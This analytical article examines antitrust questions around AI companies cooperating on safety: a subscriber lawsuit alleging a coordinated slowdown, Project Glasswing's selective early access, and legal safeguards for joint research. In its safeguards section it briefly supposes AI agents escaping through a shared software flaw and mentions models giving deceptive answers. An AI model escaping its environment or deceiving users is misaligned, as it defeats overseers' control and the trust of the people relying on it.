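On 18 September four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. They cite as evidence the public replies to Amodei's essay and a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked governments to support a slowdown. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually.

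The AI subscribers who are suing must prove that the companies had an agreement and that subscribers lost something, and both are difficult to prove. Public praise for a rival's essay is not obviously an agreement to follow it, and the companies had no published timetable or limits to follow. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers may find it just as hard to show which better model they would have had.

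Even a weak case costs money to defend, and a company's private messages about safety may become evidence in it. Lawyers may therefore tell staff to avoid all contact with rivals, even when it would help fix a shared flaw. Encouragement from officials is not a reliable defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for price fixing, although the companies said federal officials had known about and approved their actions. The White House's request that AI companies reach a consensus on standards would not by itself protect them.

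### Whether Project Glasswing could break the law

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket in April that this might break section 1, because the partners would share sensitive technical information and have exclusive use of a model that Anthropic called far more capable than any publicly available model. According to AI Central, Singh also wrote that AI companies had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting their models.

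In Anthropic's defence, a company is generally free to choose its own customers. Singh's argument is stronger if the partners agreed among themselves to keep others out, but the public record shows only that Anthropic chose them. Finding and repairing software flaws is also close to the kind of cooperation the agencies approved in 2014. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences against them. Anthropic later widened the project and opened applications, which weakens the claim that it wanted to protect its first partners from competition.

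These replies do not fully answer the complaint because, as AI Central points out, a court applying the rule of reason would consider the effects on competition even if the security reasons were sincere. It might ask why a bank or browser maker with similar security had to wait. Anthropic would have a good answer if it had applied the same written criteria to every candidate from the start, but it published detailed requirements only in October.

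### Safeguards and what they cost the research

Lawyers advise companies to define a joint project narrowly and make their own business decisions. Mondaq also recommends limiting the sensitive information they share, setting rules for participation and governance, and checking whether the project would exclude competitors. Most of this advice is compatible with good research, but some of it would slow the work.

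**Open membership** makes it harder for a competitor to claim that it was shut out, but a company may stop reporting its worst flaws if dozens of others will hear of them. Competitors usually need the finished tests and fixes more than they need to attend the meetings, so giving non-members these results on fair terms would reduce both problems.

Independent staff can collect information from each company and pass on only what the others need. Suppose three companies' agents have escaped through the same software flaw. The staff could compare the companies' logs and send out a fix without revealing which products the agents were working on. This takes longer than letting the engineers compare logs directly, and the staff may misread an entry that its author would understand. For difficult cases, engineers from the companies could meet with a lawyer present and an agenda limited to the flaw.

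Exchanging information through an intermediary can still be unlawful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos that had supplied private room prices and occupancy figures to the same pricing software. A different appeals court dismissed a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. A joint body's staff should therefore refuse commercial information that the research does not need, instead of collecting it and promising to keep it safe.

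**Limits on commercial information** usually do little to hinder safety research. Researchers can study why a model gives deceptive answers without knowing its price or who will buy it. Release dates are harder to keep confidential, because a company that asks for urgent tests reveals to its rivals that a launch is probably near. Felstead also notes that access to an unreleased model can let a competitor work out market-sensitive information. The body's own staff could run such tests and give the rivals only the safety findings. If a test needs a rival's expertise, the company could submit models at regular intervals throughout development, so that a request would reveal less about the launch.

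**Published results** are good evidence that a project benefits people besides its members, and they address part of Gomez's complaint. Researchers have to do some extra work to leave out details that would help attackers, but publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, so it probably improves the research overall.

Lawyers care most that the companies make **separate decisions** about their products. After a joint test reveals a danger, each company should decide alone whether to delay its model, and record its reasons. This doesn't hinder the research, but the findings may have less effect, because a company that would delay only if its rivals did cannot ask them to promise to do so. If the danger is serious enough to justify a common delay, the companies can take the evidence to the government and ask it to require one by law.

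A **statutory safe harbour** would do the most to encourage quick exchanges. Felstead supports a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce "a frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop conduct that would have broken the law without the exemption. The exemption would not hamper research, but a vague definition of risk could protect discussions about rivals' launches. Congress could reduce that danger by listing the technical information the exemption covers and excluding prices, release dates and limits on output.

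Felstead also suggests amending the 1984 research law to permit short delays in response to specific dangers, through a transparent process that others could review. This goes beyond what joint research needs, and it would let rivals agree to restrict output. Congress could pass the exemption for information first and consider delays separately.

Until Congress acts, the companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed project. Because they have to describe the project in advance, a review suits planned tests better than an emergency. New guidelines from the agencies would help more companies. Neither a review nor guidelines would stop a private lawsuit, although according to Mondaq, courts will probably find official guidance persuasive. Companies could combine a business review with notification under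 the 1984 law, which would limit the damages if a private plaintiff won.
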